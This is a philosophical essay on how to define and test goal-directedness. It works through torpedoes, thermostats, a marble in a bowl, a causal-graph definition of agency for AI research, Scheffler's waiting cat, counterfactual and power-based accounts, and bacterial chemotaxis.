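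The relevance of human purposes is harder to settle. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that they are irrelevant, and Rózsahegyi agrees that citing the designer is not enough. A hunter's rifle also serves human ends, but the deer has no effect on how the rifle works, while the appearance of a ship changes what the torpedo does. Suppose the ship tows a noisemaker and the torpedo turns towards the noise. The crew that fired the torpedo wanted to sink the ship, but its behaviour shows pursuit of the loudest sound, which is the goal Rosenblueth and Wiener had named. The torpedo's behaviour can therefore show a goal that differs from its owners' goal, and on this point Taylor's doubt goes too far.

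The philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose objection Rózsahegyi discusses, pointed out that the feedback definition treats a goal both as a final condition and as a source of signals to the machine. A final condition lies in the future and can't send signals. They must come from an object that already exists, such as the ship, and an object isn't a final condition. The object may also be absent, as when a cat waits at a mousehole that has no mouse in it. Moreover, the same lamp can guide a machine that seeks light and a machine that avoids it, which Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for by speaking of positive and negative goals. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal must be a relation between machine and object, and that the machine's structure determines which relation. People built that structure, so in Rózsahegyi's view, explaining why the machine has this goal and not the opposite one means referring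 to their purposes again.

### Crossing the connections to the rudder

The torpedo passes the easier part of a blocked-route test. If a current pushes it aside or the ship changes course, the error grows and the rudder corrects for it, so the torpedo has persistence and can reach the same ship by many different paths. But a simple homing torpedo would run into a breakwater between it and the ship, much as James's filings press against the card. To get around the wall, it would have to turn away from the sound for a while, and its steering counteracts such a turn.

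For the reversed-effect test, an engineer crosses the connections between the steering mechanism and the rudder, so that sound from the left now turns the torpedo right instead of left. This makes k negative. With k = −0.5, each step multiplies the error by 1.5, and an error of 16 grows to 24, 36 and 54. The error stays on one side as it grows, without the swinging caused by correcting too much. It stops growing when the sound is directly behind, because the rudder then responds to any small turn by bringing the sound behind again. If its microphones can pick up sound from every direction, the torpedo will settle on a course straight away from the ship and hold it accurately.

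On Rosenblueth and Wiener's account, nothing has gone wrong, because the torpedo has acquired a negative goal, like that of the machine that avoids light, and is attaining it. That fairly describes its behaviour after the change, but it means one can always save the claim that the machine is purposeful by changing the purpose attributed to it. The means-end test is whether the torpedo had been turning its rudder one way *because* that brought it closer to the sound. If it had, the loss of this effect should have made some difference to how it steers, but it makes none. The same signal still goes out along the same wire, and the torpedo has nothing that registers whether its turns are reducing the error.

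This answers the question about the car. If a mechanic secretly reverses the steering, a human driver who wants to hit the man will turn the wheel towards him, find the car veering off, and after some bad swerves begin to turn the wheel the other way. The mechanical controls will keep steering the car off the road. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this difference without giving up their method, since it can be observed in behaviour without looking inside the car. They missed it because they compared the driver and the controls only while steering had its usual effect. Experimenters have since reversed the effects of movement for live animals, too.

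A changed-value test can hardly be applied to the torpedo. If the target ship surrenders while the torpedo is running, the crew that fired it will want it to miss, but the torpedo will keep its course. Making the collision bad for the torpedo itself wouldn't help, because the collision already destroys it. Nothing counts as better or worse for the torpedo, apart from what its makers and users want. Nahas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who complained that cybernetics had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out.

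The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, one of Wiener's teachers, considered thermostats and governors as early as 1917. Nahas reports that Perry was willing to group them with other self-adjusting processes but doubted that one could speak of means and ends in them. When the surroundings change, the device responds by a constant rule, and the response happens to restore the balance. Perry thought that a response is a means only when the animal has come to use it through trial and error, because it works. The torpedo's connections also have such a history, but the engineers did the trial and error, and they kept the arrangement that homed and would have rejected its mirror image.

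Part of that history could go into the machine. Suppose the torpedo compares each error with the last, and changes the sign of k whenever the error has grown. With the connections crossed, its error goes from 16 to 24, it reverses its steering, and the error then falls to 12, 6 and 3. It has passed the test that the simple torpedo failed, after a single increase in error. But the rule fails when the fault is over-correction. With k = 2.5, the error goes from 16 to −24, which also counts as growth, so the torpedo reverses steering that had been turning it the right way, and its next error is −84. To handle both faults, it would have to detect whether the error had grown on the same side or the opposite one, and reverse its steering in the first case but soften it in the second.

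The 1943 classification has no level for this ability. It places only prediction above feedback, and a torpedo that predicted the ship's path but had its connections crossed would steer away from the predicted meeting place instead of from the ship.

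## The thermostat, the marble in a bowl and the reversed heater

A marble at the bottom of a round bowl rolls back there after a push in any direction, as long as it stays below the rim. By the usual definitions it is both plastic and persistent, but Bedau classes it with the pendulum as a system that isn't really goal-directed. A thermostat also brings a room back to its set temperature after a disturbance, and it counts as purposive under the 1943 feedback definition. Philosophers who wanted to keep something like that definition had to find a feature that the thermostat has and the marble lacks.

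Another option is to count the marble as goal-directed to a low degree, and Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, asks why we shouldn't. The marble returns to the bottom in only a narrow range of circumstances, since it won't travel back into the bowl from the floor, whereas a homing missile can reach its target in many more. Ernest Nagel agreed that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can compensate for. But he excluded marbles because including them would mean including nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. This is a weak reason, since "heavy" is a useful word even though everything on earth has some weight. A better reason is that the range of disturbances may be the wrong thing to measure. The marble would return from more places in a wider and deeper bowl, but that wouldn't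 make it any more like Romeo.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel tried to exclude the marble with a further condition, which he took from G. Sommerhoff. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that within certain limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", but Nagel's example makes it clearer. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, two spinning arms spread apart as the engine speeds up, and their movement reduces the supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, any speed of the engine can occur with any spread of the arms. The two vary together only because somebody joined the parts, not because a law of nature connects them.

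A thermostat passes for the same reason. If the wire to the heater is cut, the heater can be on or off whether the room is at 15 degrees or 25. Once the wire is reconnected, the heater is on when the room is cold.

For the marble, the disturbed variable is its distance from the bottom and the correcting variable is the force that pushes it back. If the bowl has radius R and the marble has mass m, then at a small distance x from the bottom the force is approximately

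F = −mgx/R,

where g is the strength of gravity and the minus sign means that the force points towards the bottom. Once x has a value, so does F. A marble two centimetres to the left can't be subject to a force that pushes it further left, or to no force at all. The two variables are not independent, so Nagel's condition seems to exclude the marble, as he wanted.

Bedau argues that this success is only apparent, because it is unclear which variables have to be independent. If any two will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since the band's length varies with temperature and gravity doesn't. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob hung above a magnet qualifies. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum is excluded, but so is the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to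 the concentration of water and not to each other.

On the most natural reading, the disturbance must be independent of the correction. This would exclude the governor and the thermostat as well as the marble, because the correction matches the disturbance in any goal-directed system that works properly. Nagel replied that we should ignore any match that results from how the system's parts fit together. Bedau answered that if the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns when pushed, so its return also depends on how the system is put together.

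The formula supports his view. The radius R comes from the bowl, not from a law of nature. In a flatter bowl R is larger and the force weaker, and if the bowl is upside down, with the marble balanced on top, the minus sign becomes a plus. Gravity makes the force on the marble depend on its position only because of the bowl's shape, much as electricity makes the heater respond to the temperature only because of the wiring.

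The marble and the thermostat differ in a way that Nagel's condition doesn't state. The push that moves the marble up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy that returns it. A cold draught doesn't supply the heat that warms the room again, and only affects when the heater burns its fuel. But Bedau wouldn't accept an outside source of energy as a sign of a goal either. He adds parts to his pendulum until it has an electromagnet that runs off a distant waterfall and a temperature that depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and he sees no goal in it at any stage.

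Bedau thinks the marble lacks value, because its return to the bottom does nobody any good. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it to keep its balance, or if a person used them to check whether a table was steady, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, although it would move exactly as before. This may be right about the ordinary use of words like "goal", but an experimenter could not detect the difference by doing anything to the marble. Value also doesn't settle whether a correction happens because of what it achieves, since a correction can be useful by luck. To find that out, an experimenter has to change what the correction achieves.

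### Events and the rules that govern them

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the reversed-effect test into a definition of agency, intended as a reliable way to recognise goal-directed systems. An agent in the paper's sense is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in response to its inputs.

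Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to make the most profit, and it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size and water would run past it. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counted a system as an agent if a goal gave a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent.

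To make the idea exact, they use a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square.

Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can change the second. One set of nodes, which they call "object-level" variables, stands for the events of a single trial: the mouse's choice, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from the choice to the square and from the square to the cheese. Each event also has a second node, which they call a "mechanism" variable, for the rule that governs it. The mouse's policy governs its choice, the slipperiness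 p governs where it ends up, and the cheese's usual place q governs whether that square has cheese.

The experimenter next looks for arrows between the rules by changing one rule, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether another rule changes. In the mouse's case, we can work out what should happen. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the mouse chooses left, its probability of getting the cheese is one minus that.

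| Mouse goes the way it chose (p) | Cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse does best to choose left to land on the right. If its policy switches when the ice changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the rule for slipping to the policy. This arrow runs against the order of events, because the mouse slips after it chooses. It doesn't imply backward causation, since the mouse can learn about the ice from earlier trials.

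The mouse must have that opportunity because an animal can't respond to a change it has no information about, which is also why Bennett amended Taylor's rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine many trials. Changing the ice on every trial changes a rule, and the mouse can adapt to it. Changing it on one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, changes only an event, and the mouse's mistake on that trial doesn't count against it.

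An arrow into the policy is not enough to make the choice a decision, because the policy might have changed for some unrelated reason. So the experimenter stops the choice from affecting the outcome, for example by tossing a coin to decide which square the mouse is moved to, whatever it chose. A mouse that chose a side to get the cheese now has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. If its policy still changes with the cheese's location, perhaps because the mouse turns towards the smell, the choice does not count as a decision made to get the cheese.

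A similar cut separates ends from means. If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese in either square, it should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. The cheese is the end, because the policy depends on it directly and getting it leads to nothing further in the graph.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system if certain assumptions hold. The agents must respond to every change in the best possible way, the experimenter must be able to impose any change, and only a decision can have a rule that responds to its effects in this way. The proof therefore gives no reason to believe that adapting in this way makes something an agent, because it assumes this.

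### Reversing the heater

A thermostat can take the mouse's place in the graph. The events are then the thermostat switching the heater on or off, the heating of the room, and how close the room is to 20 degrees. The thermostat's policy is "on below 20, off above". Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room whenever it is on. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat's output has changed, since it used to switch the heater off every so often and now leaves it on all night. But its policy is the same, so there is no arrow from the heater's rule to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

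A fair test needs a change that makes some other policy better. Reversing the heater does this, because "off below 20, on above" at least doesn't chill a cold room, and it keeps the room comfortable in summer. With a slightly stronger heater, the old policy would still have worked, so even the cleverest agent would have had no reason to give it up.

If the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built the thermostat that way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they treat trained programs similarly. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The greenhouse vent also got its purpose from its makers.

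The rock can pass on the same terms if a plumber picked it out of a heap to plug the pipe. Taken alone, the rock, the marble and the thermostat all fail, and the difference Nagel hoped to find between the marble and the thermostat doesn't change the result. The thermostat does behave differently on a cold night, but like the torpedo with its connections crossed, it can't change its way of correcting an error when that way stops working.

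### Which system, how much time, and what counts as a rule

A thermostat together with its designers is an odd sort of object, so one might prefer to apply the definition only to the device itself. But it's not enough to ask whether the device's policy would change. A comparison in *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) helps to show why. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a noise when struck, which so annoys someone nearby that he tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. In the same way, a thermostat might have a watchful owner who would swap its wires as soon as the heater began to cool the room. Its policy would then change if its actions had a different effect, but only because of the owner.

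An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which parts may adapt. The thermostat fails and the household passes without contradiction, because they are different systems. The same distinction helps with a thermostat that formed by accident in a scrapyard and is identical to a factory-made one. Tugby explains that for theorists such as Nagel, goal-directedness depends on how a system is organised now, so an accident could produce it. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the two devices also get the same result when considered alone, since both fail. Only the factory-made thermostat has makers, and it belongs to a larger system that includes them and passes.

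The result also depends on how much time the system has. Within an hour of the reversal, nothing in an empty house changes. Within a week the family may have come home and called an electrician, and within a few years a manufacturer may have redesigned its thermostats. Critics of the definition have asked whether a spinal reflex, such as the frog's wipe, counts as a policy. One answer is that frogs would have evolved a different reflex in a world where wiping made things worse, so the reflex gets its purpose from evolution, as the thermostat does from engineers. This is reasonable, but if the time limit is long enough for evolution, almost everything that living things do would pass the test. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular frog is acting with purpose. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy only after learning has settled, and note that complete precision would take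 infinitely many trials, so a practical test also needs a time limit.

A harder objection is that the graph works only after someone has sorted the variables into events and rules, and a physical device doesn't come with them sorted. Suppose an improved thermostat works like the torpedo that could reverse its own steering. It checks the room's temperature after every ten minutes of running the heater, and swaps its "on" and "off" if the error has grown. With the heater reversed, it soon stops chilling the room. The thermostat passes if its policy is its current setting, since that has changed, but fails like the ordinary one if its policy is the whole procedure, including the check and the swap, since that has stayed the same.

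Kenton and colleagues have a partial answer, which uses the example of a program that repeatedly chooses one of several gambling machines and receives a payout. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first and what it won. If we leave the events of the first round out of the graph but keep their influence, that influence becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph like the mouse's. On this approach, a rule is whatever governs an event within a round, and it can change between rounds.

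This works well when the rounds are obvious, as with a mouse that someone keeps putting back in the middle square. It is less obvious what counts as a round for the improved thermostat. If each ten-minute check ends a round, the swap happens between rounds and the thermostat passes, but if a round lasts all winter, the swap happens during it. There is a similar problem with people, because someone who is told once that the heater now cools the room can change policy immediately, even in the middle of the experimenter's round.

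### Whether the choices are arbitrary

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on which variables the graph includes. Their example uses a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out the readings makes it the goal. They consider none of these descriptions unreasonable.

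Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to agency in general. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a prior commitment that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. For example, a person's stick can fall inside or outside the boundary, depending on what the person is doing with it. They rely on Kenton and colleagues to argue that whether something is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables.

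Goals are even less constrained. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output. A fixed rule that links each input to an output counts as adaptive if adaptation only requires the output to change, but not if it requires the rule to change.

Nagel had already suspected something similar in 1961. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from that year in which Nagel left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Nagel thought the same system might often fall on either side, depending on one's perspective. He pointed out that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was moving to its natural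 place.

Abel and colleagues show that the answer can vary with the frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they also claim. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but neither speed is a matter of opinion. In the same way, once someone has specified the device, the time limit and what counts as the device's policy, the observer can't choose the result of reversing the heater. Some frames also suit a question better than others. If the mouse's entire way of learning counted as its policy, even the mouse would never change its policy, and the experiment couldn't distinguish a mouse that learns from one that doesn't. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. If that is possible, the choice is not arbitrary in any damaging sense.

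The test is still useful, then, even though its result depends on the frame. The comparison with speed makes it look more exact than it is, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say that they don't yet have even an exact definition of a frame. Without such rules, someone determined to find an agent could keep enlarging the system or extending the time limit until something adapted. The best protection is to fix the frame before the experiment, according to what one wants to know. For example, a family going to bed after a botched repair wants to know whether the thermostat will adapt by itself before morning, so it doesn't matter what its designers would have done.

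## The cat waiting at an empty mousehole

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, like Sommerhoff and Nagel, explained goal-directedness by plasticity and persistence, without referring to desires or intentions. On such a theory, we identify a system's goal by watching many trials and noting which outcome it keeps reaching by different routes and despite disturbances. Lowell Nissen, a later critic, called this approach "trial and success". It suits a thermostat, which succeeds many times a day, but much purposive behaviour never succeeds. A torpedo that over-corrects may never hit its ship, and in one of Okasha's examples, a fish swims back to the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up.

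Israel Scheffler examined teleology in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and returned to it in 1963 with the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. Tugby uses the cat to explain two problems for theories like Braithwaite's. One is how to distinguish a cat that is hunting without success from a cat that isn't hunting. Scheffler's cat catches nothing, and if the hole is empty, there is no mouse for it to catch by any route.

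Braithwaite could answer that other cats have caught mice after crouching like this. But no one has ever achieved some goals, such as finding a fountain of eternal youth. He could instead drop the requirement that the behaviour reach its goal, but then he faces Scheffler's other problem, that the same behaviour fits many goals. The cat might equally be crouching to catch a bird. And if someone put a bowl of cream within reach, the cat would go for it as surely as for a mouse. Since neither the cream nor a mouse has appeared, the cat's behaviour so far doesn't show which of them is its goal.

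If having a goal consists in showing a certain pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits a mouse and a bowl of cream equally well, then there is no fact for an observer to discover about which of them the cat is after. Most cat owners would reply that the cat intends to catch a mouse. Braithwaite couldn't use that answer, because an intention is itself directed at an end, and he was trying to explain ends by mechanical causes.

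### If a mouse had come out

The natural repair is to define the goal by what the cat would have done. Andrew Woodfield pointed this out in 1976, and there were precedents. Sommerhoff had put some of his definitions in counterfactual terms, and Nagel described the kidneys by what they would have done if more water had entered the blood. For Scheffler's cat, the definition would be roughly this:

*The cat is crouching to catch a mouse if and only if, had a mouse come out of the hole, the cat would have caught it, giving chase if necessary.*

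The empty hole is no longer a problem, and the definition doesn't mention wanting or intending. But because it says "if and only if", a single counterexample would refute it, either a cat that is after a mouse but wouldn't catch it or a cat that would catch a mouse without being after one.

Tugby finds cases of both kinds by drawing on a dispute about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. A glass may be fragile even if it never breaks, so philosophers tried to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck the glass. In 1994 C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to such definitions by describing a device that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live while untouched, even though no current would flow if someone touched it.

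The cat's owner can take the place of the device. Suppose the cat is crouching to catch a mouse, and its owner would put down a dish of salmon, which the cat much prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would forget the mouse and eat the salmon. So it would not have caught the mouse, and by the definition it was never after one. The definition fails because the mouse's appearance, which was supposed to reveal the cat's goal, also removes that goal.

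Nissen had published similar cases about people in 1981. One person means to unlock a door but would give up once they saw how formidable the lock looked. Another means to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as they tried. These cases are harder to dismiss than the salmon, because a person who turned back at the lock would know that they had set out to open the door. In the cat's case, a defender of the definition could say that the story assumes what the cat wanted and that nothing in its behaviour obliges us to agree.

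David Lewis proposed a way to repair definitions of dispositions, and Tugby adapts it to the cat. Devices like Martin's usually work by changing something in the object, so Lewis considered only cases in which the object keeps the inner property responsible for its disposition long enough for the effect to appear. The definition would then be that the cat would have caught the mouse if a mouse had come out *and* the cat had kept certain bodily and mental features until the chase was over. This excludes the salmon case, because a cat that had kept those features would have ignored the dish. The obvious candidate for these features is the desire for a mouse, but naming it would bring purpose back into the definition. Lewis's formula avoids this by requiring only that some suitable property exist, without naming it.

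### The bird that always misses

Even if the animal doesn't change, something outside it can interfere. Lewis's critics gave the example of a pile of uranium large enough for a runaway chain reaction. Boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction, but the uranium keeps its own properties and its disposition to react.

The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that regularly misses its target, wounding animals without killing them. Tugby adds that unusual shadows cast by the prey in that place might be confusing the bird. Under the counterfactual definition, the bird is diving to kill only if it would kill the prey it dived at. It wouldn't, so the definition wrongly implies that killing isn't its goal. Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the bird keeps its eyesight, strength and hunger throughout the dive.

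The same bird also refutes the definition because the definition assigns it a goal it doesn't have. Whenever the bird meets prey, it pursues the animal persistently and ends by wounding it. By the definition, its goal is to wound, although it would much rather have killed the animal and eaten it. Likewise, the cat at the mousehole would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream. The same problem arises even when a cat isn't hunting. A cat dozing in the sun beside the hole might well wake and catch a mouse that ran past, but it isn't dozing in order to catch one.

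Woodfield had suggested, on Braithwaite's behalf, that the definition should require behaviour that would have reached the goal if no obstacle had been present and nothing essential had been missing. By this definition, the bird was diving to kill, because it would have killed its prey without the shadows. The missing mouse also counts as an obstacle, so the definition covers the cat at the empty hole.

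It is hard to say what an obstacle is. Nobody could list everything that might spoil a hunt. But if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, and Tugby objects that this is trivially true. It would be true even of a cushion lying by the hole. Whether something is an obstacle also depends on the goal. The shadows hinder a bird trying to kill, but they would help one trying only to wound. The absence of a mouse is an obstacle to catching mice, and the absence of cream is an obstacle to drinking cream, so under Woodfield's clause the waiting cat could still count as seeking cream.

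David Manley and Ryan Wasserman later proposed defining a disposition by what would happen in a suitable proportion of cases. The salmon and the shadows would then matter less, since the cat would catch the mouse in most imaginable situations. Tugby considers the proposal one of the more promising, but reports a worry that it too is trivial, presumably because so much depends on the word "suitable". It also doesn't solve the problem of the cream, which the cat would go for in nearly every case. Tugby suspects that the counterfactual approach is wrong, but doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition can succeed.

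### A bad definition can leave a good test

All these counterexamples are aimed at a definition. We can still use what an animal would do as evidence of its goal. Okasha distinguishes the two in discussing an argument of Nagel's. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved inner program controls it. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so we must be recognising goals in some other way. Okasha replies that Nagel has confused what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell. The way we tell is at best a "defeasible guide", meaning that further evidence can overturn its result.

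An electrician's tester lights up when it touches a live wire. Martin's device would defeat it by cutting the power, so being live can't *mean* lighting the tester. Electricians can still use their testers, because such devices are rare and electricians can look for them. The owner with the salmon is no worse a problem for an experimenter, who can ask the owner to leave the room. The experimenter can also move the bird of prey to a place without the shadows and, if it still misses, offer it an animal that is already wounded. The bird should attack the animal if it wanted to kill, but leave it alone if it wanted only to wound.

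The cream reveals a deeper fault in the definition that no precaution would fix. The definition depends on what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, not on whether its crouching has anything to do with mice. The means-end test is about the crouching itself. If the cat crouches because crouching leads to a mouse, it should stop once it learns that it no longer does. To test this, the experimenter lets the cat watch someone catch the mouse, carry it off and brick up the hole. A cat that was waiting for the mouse should soon leave. If the cat instead watches the experimenter pour the cream down the sink, it should stay. The dozing cat should keep dozing in both cases.

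This test can show that the cat's goal is a mouse rather than cream, but it can't rule out every other goal. A cat that leaves the bricked-up hole may have been waiting for a mouse, for a meal, or for anything small that runs. If it hunts just as keenly after a large dinner, a meal is less likely to be the goal. If it is just as keen on a hole from which only clockwork mice emerge, even after catching several, its goal may be anything small that runs. Each experiment rules out some goals, but one can always think of another that fits all the results so far. Scheffler's problem of multiple goals therefore limits the test as well as the definition, although in practice a biologist may not need to narrow the goal any further.

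If the cat ignores a mouse in a single trial, that is weak evidence that it wasn't waiting for one, because the trial itself may have changed what the cat wanted. The experimenter has to repeat the trial in different circumstances, and should be more cautious about a negative result when the animal had something else it would rather do.

### What could fix the goal

If counterfactuals don't make it true that the cat is after a mouse, an inner representation of a mouse may be what does. This would be a brain state that stands for what the cat is trying to get. Such a state can exist when the hole is empty, when the owner is about to produce salmon and when a bird's every dive goes wrong. Okasha also describes a mechanism by which a system can compare the state it represents with its current state, then act to change its current state. The representation needn't be conscious, since cognitive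 scientists regularly attribute representations to parts of the nervous system that the animal is unaware of. Okasha thinks representation is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common, if they have anything in common.

Representation is harder to attribute to simple systems. Tugby doubts that they can literally contain representations, and Nagel similarly saw no useful sense in which the genetic material of a tadpole turning into a frog resembles a belief or a desire. One could reply that the genes represent the adult frog in some weaker sense, but Okasha regards this as more controversial than representation in the brain. If the genes don't represent the adult frog, then either the tadpole's growth isn't goal-directed or representation isn't what makes things goal-directed.

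Behaviour can also mislead us about representations. Predatory *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before setting out. Okasha reports experiments showing that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. This simple rule takes the spider round the obstacle, so it could, like the spinal frog, pass a blocked-route test without a plan.

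Tugby prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real property that nothing simpler can explain. Salt is soluble even if it stays dry forever. On this view, it would dissolve in water because it has a power to dissolve. The counterfactual is a symptom of the power, as a rash is a symptom of measles. Goal-directed systems have a special kind of power, one that is plastic and persistent. The cat at the empty hole has a power directed at catching mice, even though the salmon prevents us from seeing it at work.

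Philosophers disagree about how a power can be directed at something that never happens. Some compare a power to a thought, which can be about a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist. Others hold that one property, such as solubility, is related to another, such as dissolving. Nick Kroll treats being directed at an end as basic and doesn't try to explain it further. Tugby admits that powers may not account for impossible goals, and that almost every power will count as goal-directed if the required flexibility is set low enough.

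This account explains why the salmon and the shadows are misleading, since a power can exist without showing itself. It helps less with the cream, because the crouching cat has both the power to catch mice and the power to find and drink cream. Someone who believes in powers can say that only the one for mice is active, but the reason to think so would have to come from experiments like the bricked-up hole. This is no objection to powers as an account of what goals are, but it means that they can't replace the test.

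### Goals as standards for mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, start from the fact that living things can make mistakes. They want to describe goal-directedness before anyone tries to explain it, so they don't assume that the organism has an inner goal, belief or desire. They argue that goal-directed activities are alike in that they can go well or badly. An action can be too early or too late, too strong or too weak, or a response to the wrong thing.

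Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. A clot should form when a blood vessel is injured, but the platelets, the small cells that start the clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning something that is distinct from what calls for action but accompanies it reliably enough to be useful. The marker can also occur without an injury, on a fatty deposit in an artery, and the clot that forms there may block the artery. The platelets have then made a mistake, although they responded to the sequence as they always do.

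Scheffler's cat fits this description. It presumably crouched because of a smell or a scratching noise, both of which are markers for mice. If the mouse has left and only its smell remains, the cat is mistaken about mice rather than cream, because nothing that usually goes with cream brought it to the hole. The marker therefore gives us a reason to say the cat is after a mouse, even if it never catches one.

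Hill and colleagues use the same idea to answer an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised to Nagel's theory in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system uses its usual mechanisms to attack the body's own cells, so Matthen and Levy argued that Nagel would have to call the destruction of the body its goal. According to Hill and colleagues, the immune system's goal is still to destroy infections. It attacks the wrong target because it can't distinguish the markers on some of the body's cells from those of an infection.

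This is the right thing to say about autoimmune disease, but it relies on already knowing the goal. If the goal were to destroy the body's cells, the attack would be no mistake. *Mistakes in action* also mentions the goal of the organism's behaviour in its definition of a marker, so the definition can't give Braithwaite the account of goals in other terms that he wanted. Hill and colleagues don't promise such an account. They take it as agreed that organisms have survival goals, such as feeding and avoiding predators. This seems enough for clotting, but it is less clear that it is enough for toads, which approach rectangles that move along their longer axis, as a worm does. Approaching such a rectangle is a mistake if the goal is to catch food, but not if the goal is to catch worm-shaped things. Only the fact that toads need food makes the first description better.

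Other philosophers have tried to explain where such standards come from. Many appeal to natural selection and count a response as mistaken if it fails to do what it did for the animal's ancestors. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, appeal to the organism's self-maintenance. Neither account would give a standard for a torpedo that follows a noisemaker, since a torpedo has no ancestors of the relevant kind and does nothing to maintain itself. It would be mistaken only by the standards of the people who launched it. Nagel, who wanted a single theory for animals and machines, would have thought this a serious defect in both accounts.

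Sometimes, however, an experimenter can find a standard inside the animal. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating their fathers, practising thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in the young birds' brains. Dopamine is a chemical also involved in learning from food rewards. The neurons were more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song, although nobody was rewarding the bird. If that activity measures how far each attempt falls short, experimenters could use it to tell which song a finch was trying to learn, even if the finch never managed to sing it.

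## The bacterium that swims towards sugar it cannot use

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no neurons from which an experimenter could read a standard, as one might with the young finch. But it swims towards certain sugars and amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Biologists can breed cells that lack a single part of the machinery for chemotaxis. They can also breed cells that cannot use a particular sugar and check whether these cells still swim towards it.

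### How a cell climbs a gradient

*E. coli* cannot swim straight to the source of a chemical because Brownian motion, the jostling of a small object by water molecules, keeps knocking it off course, as the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* explains. A cell can veer by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*.

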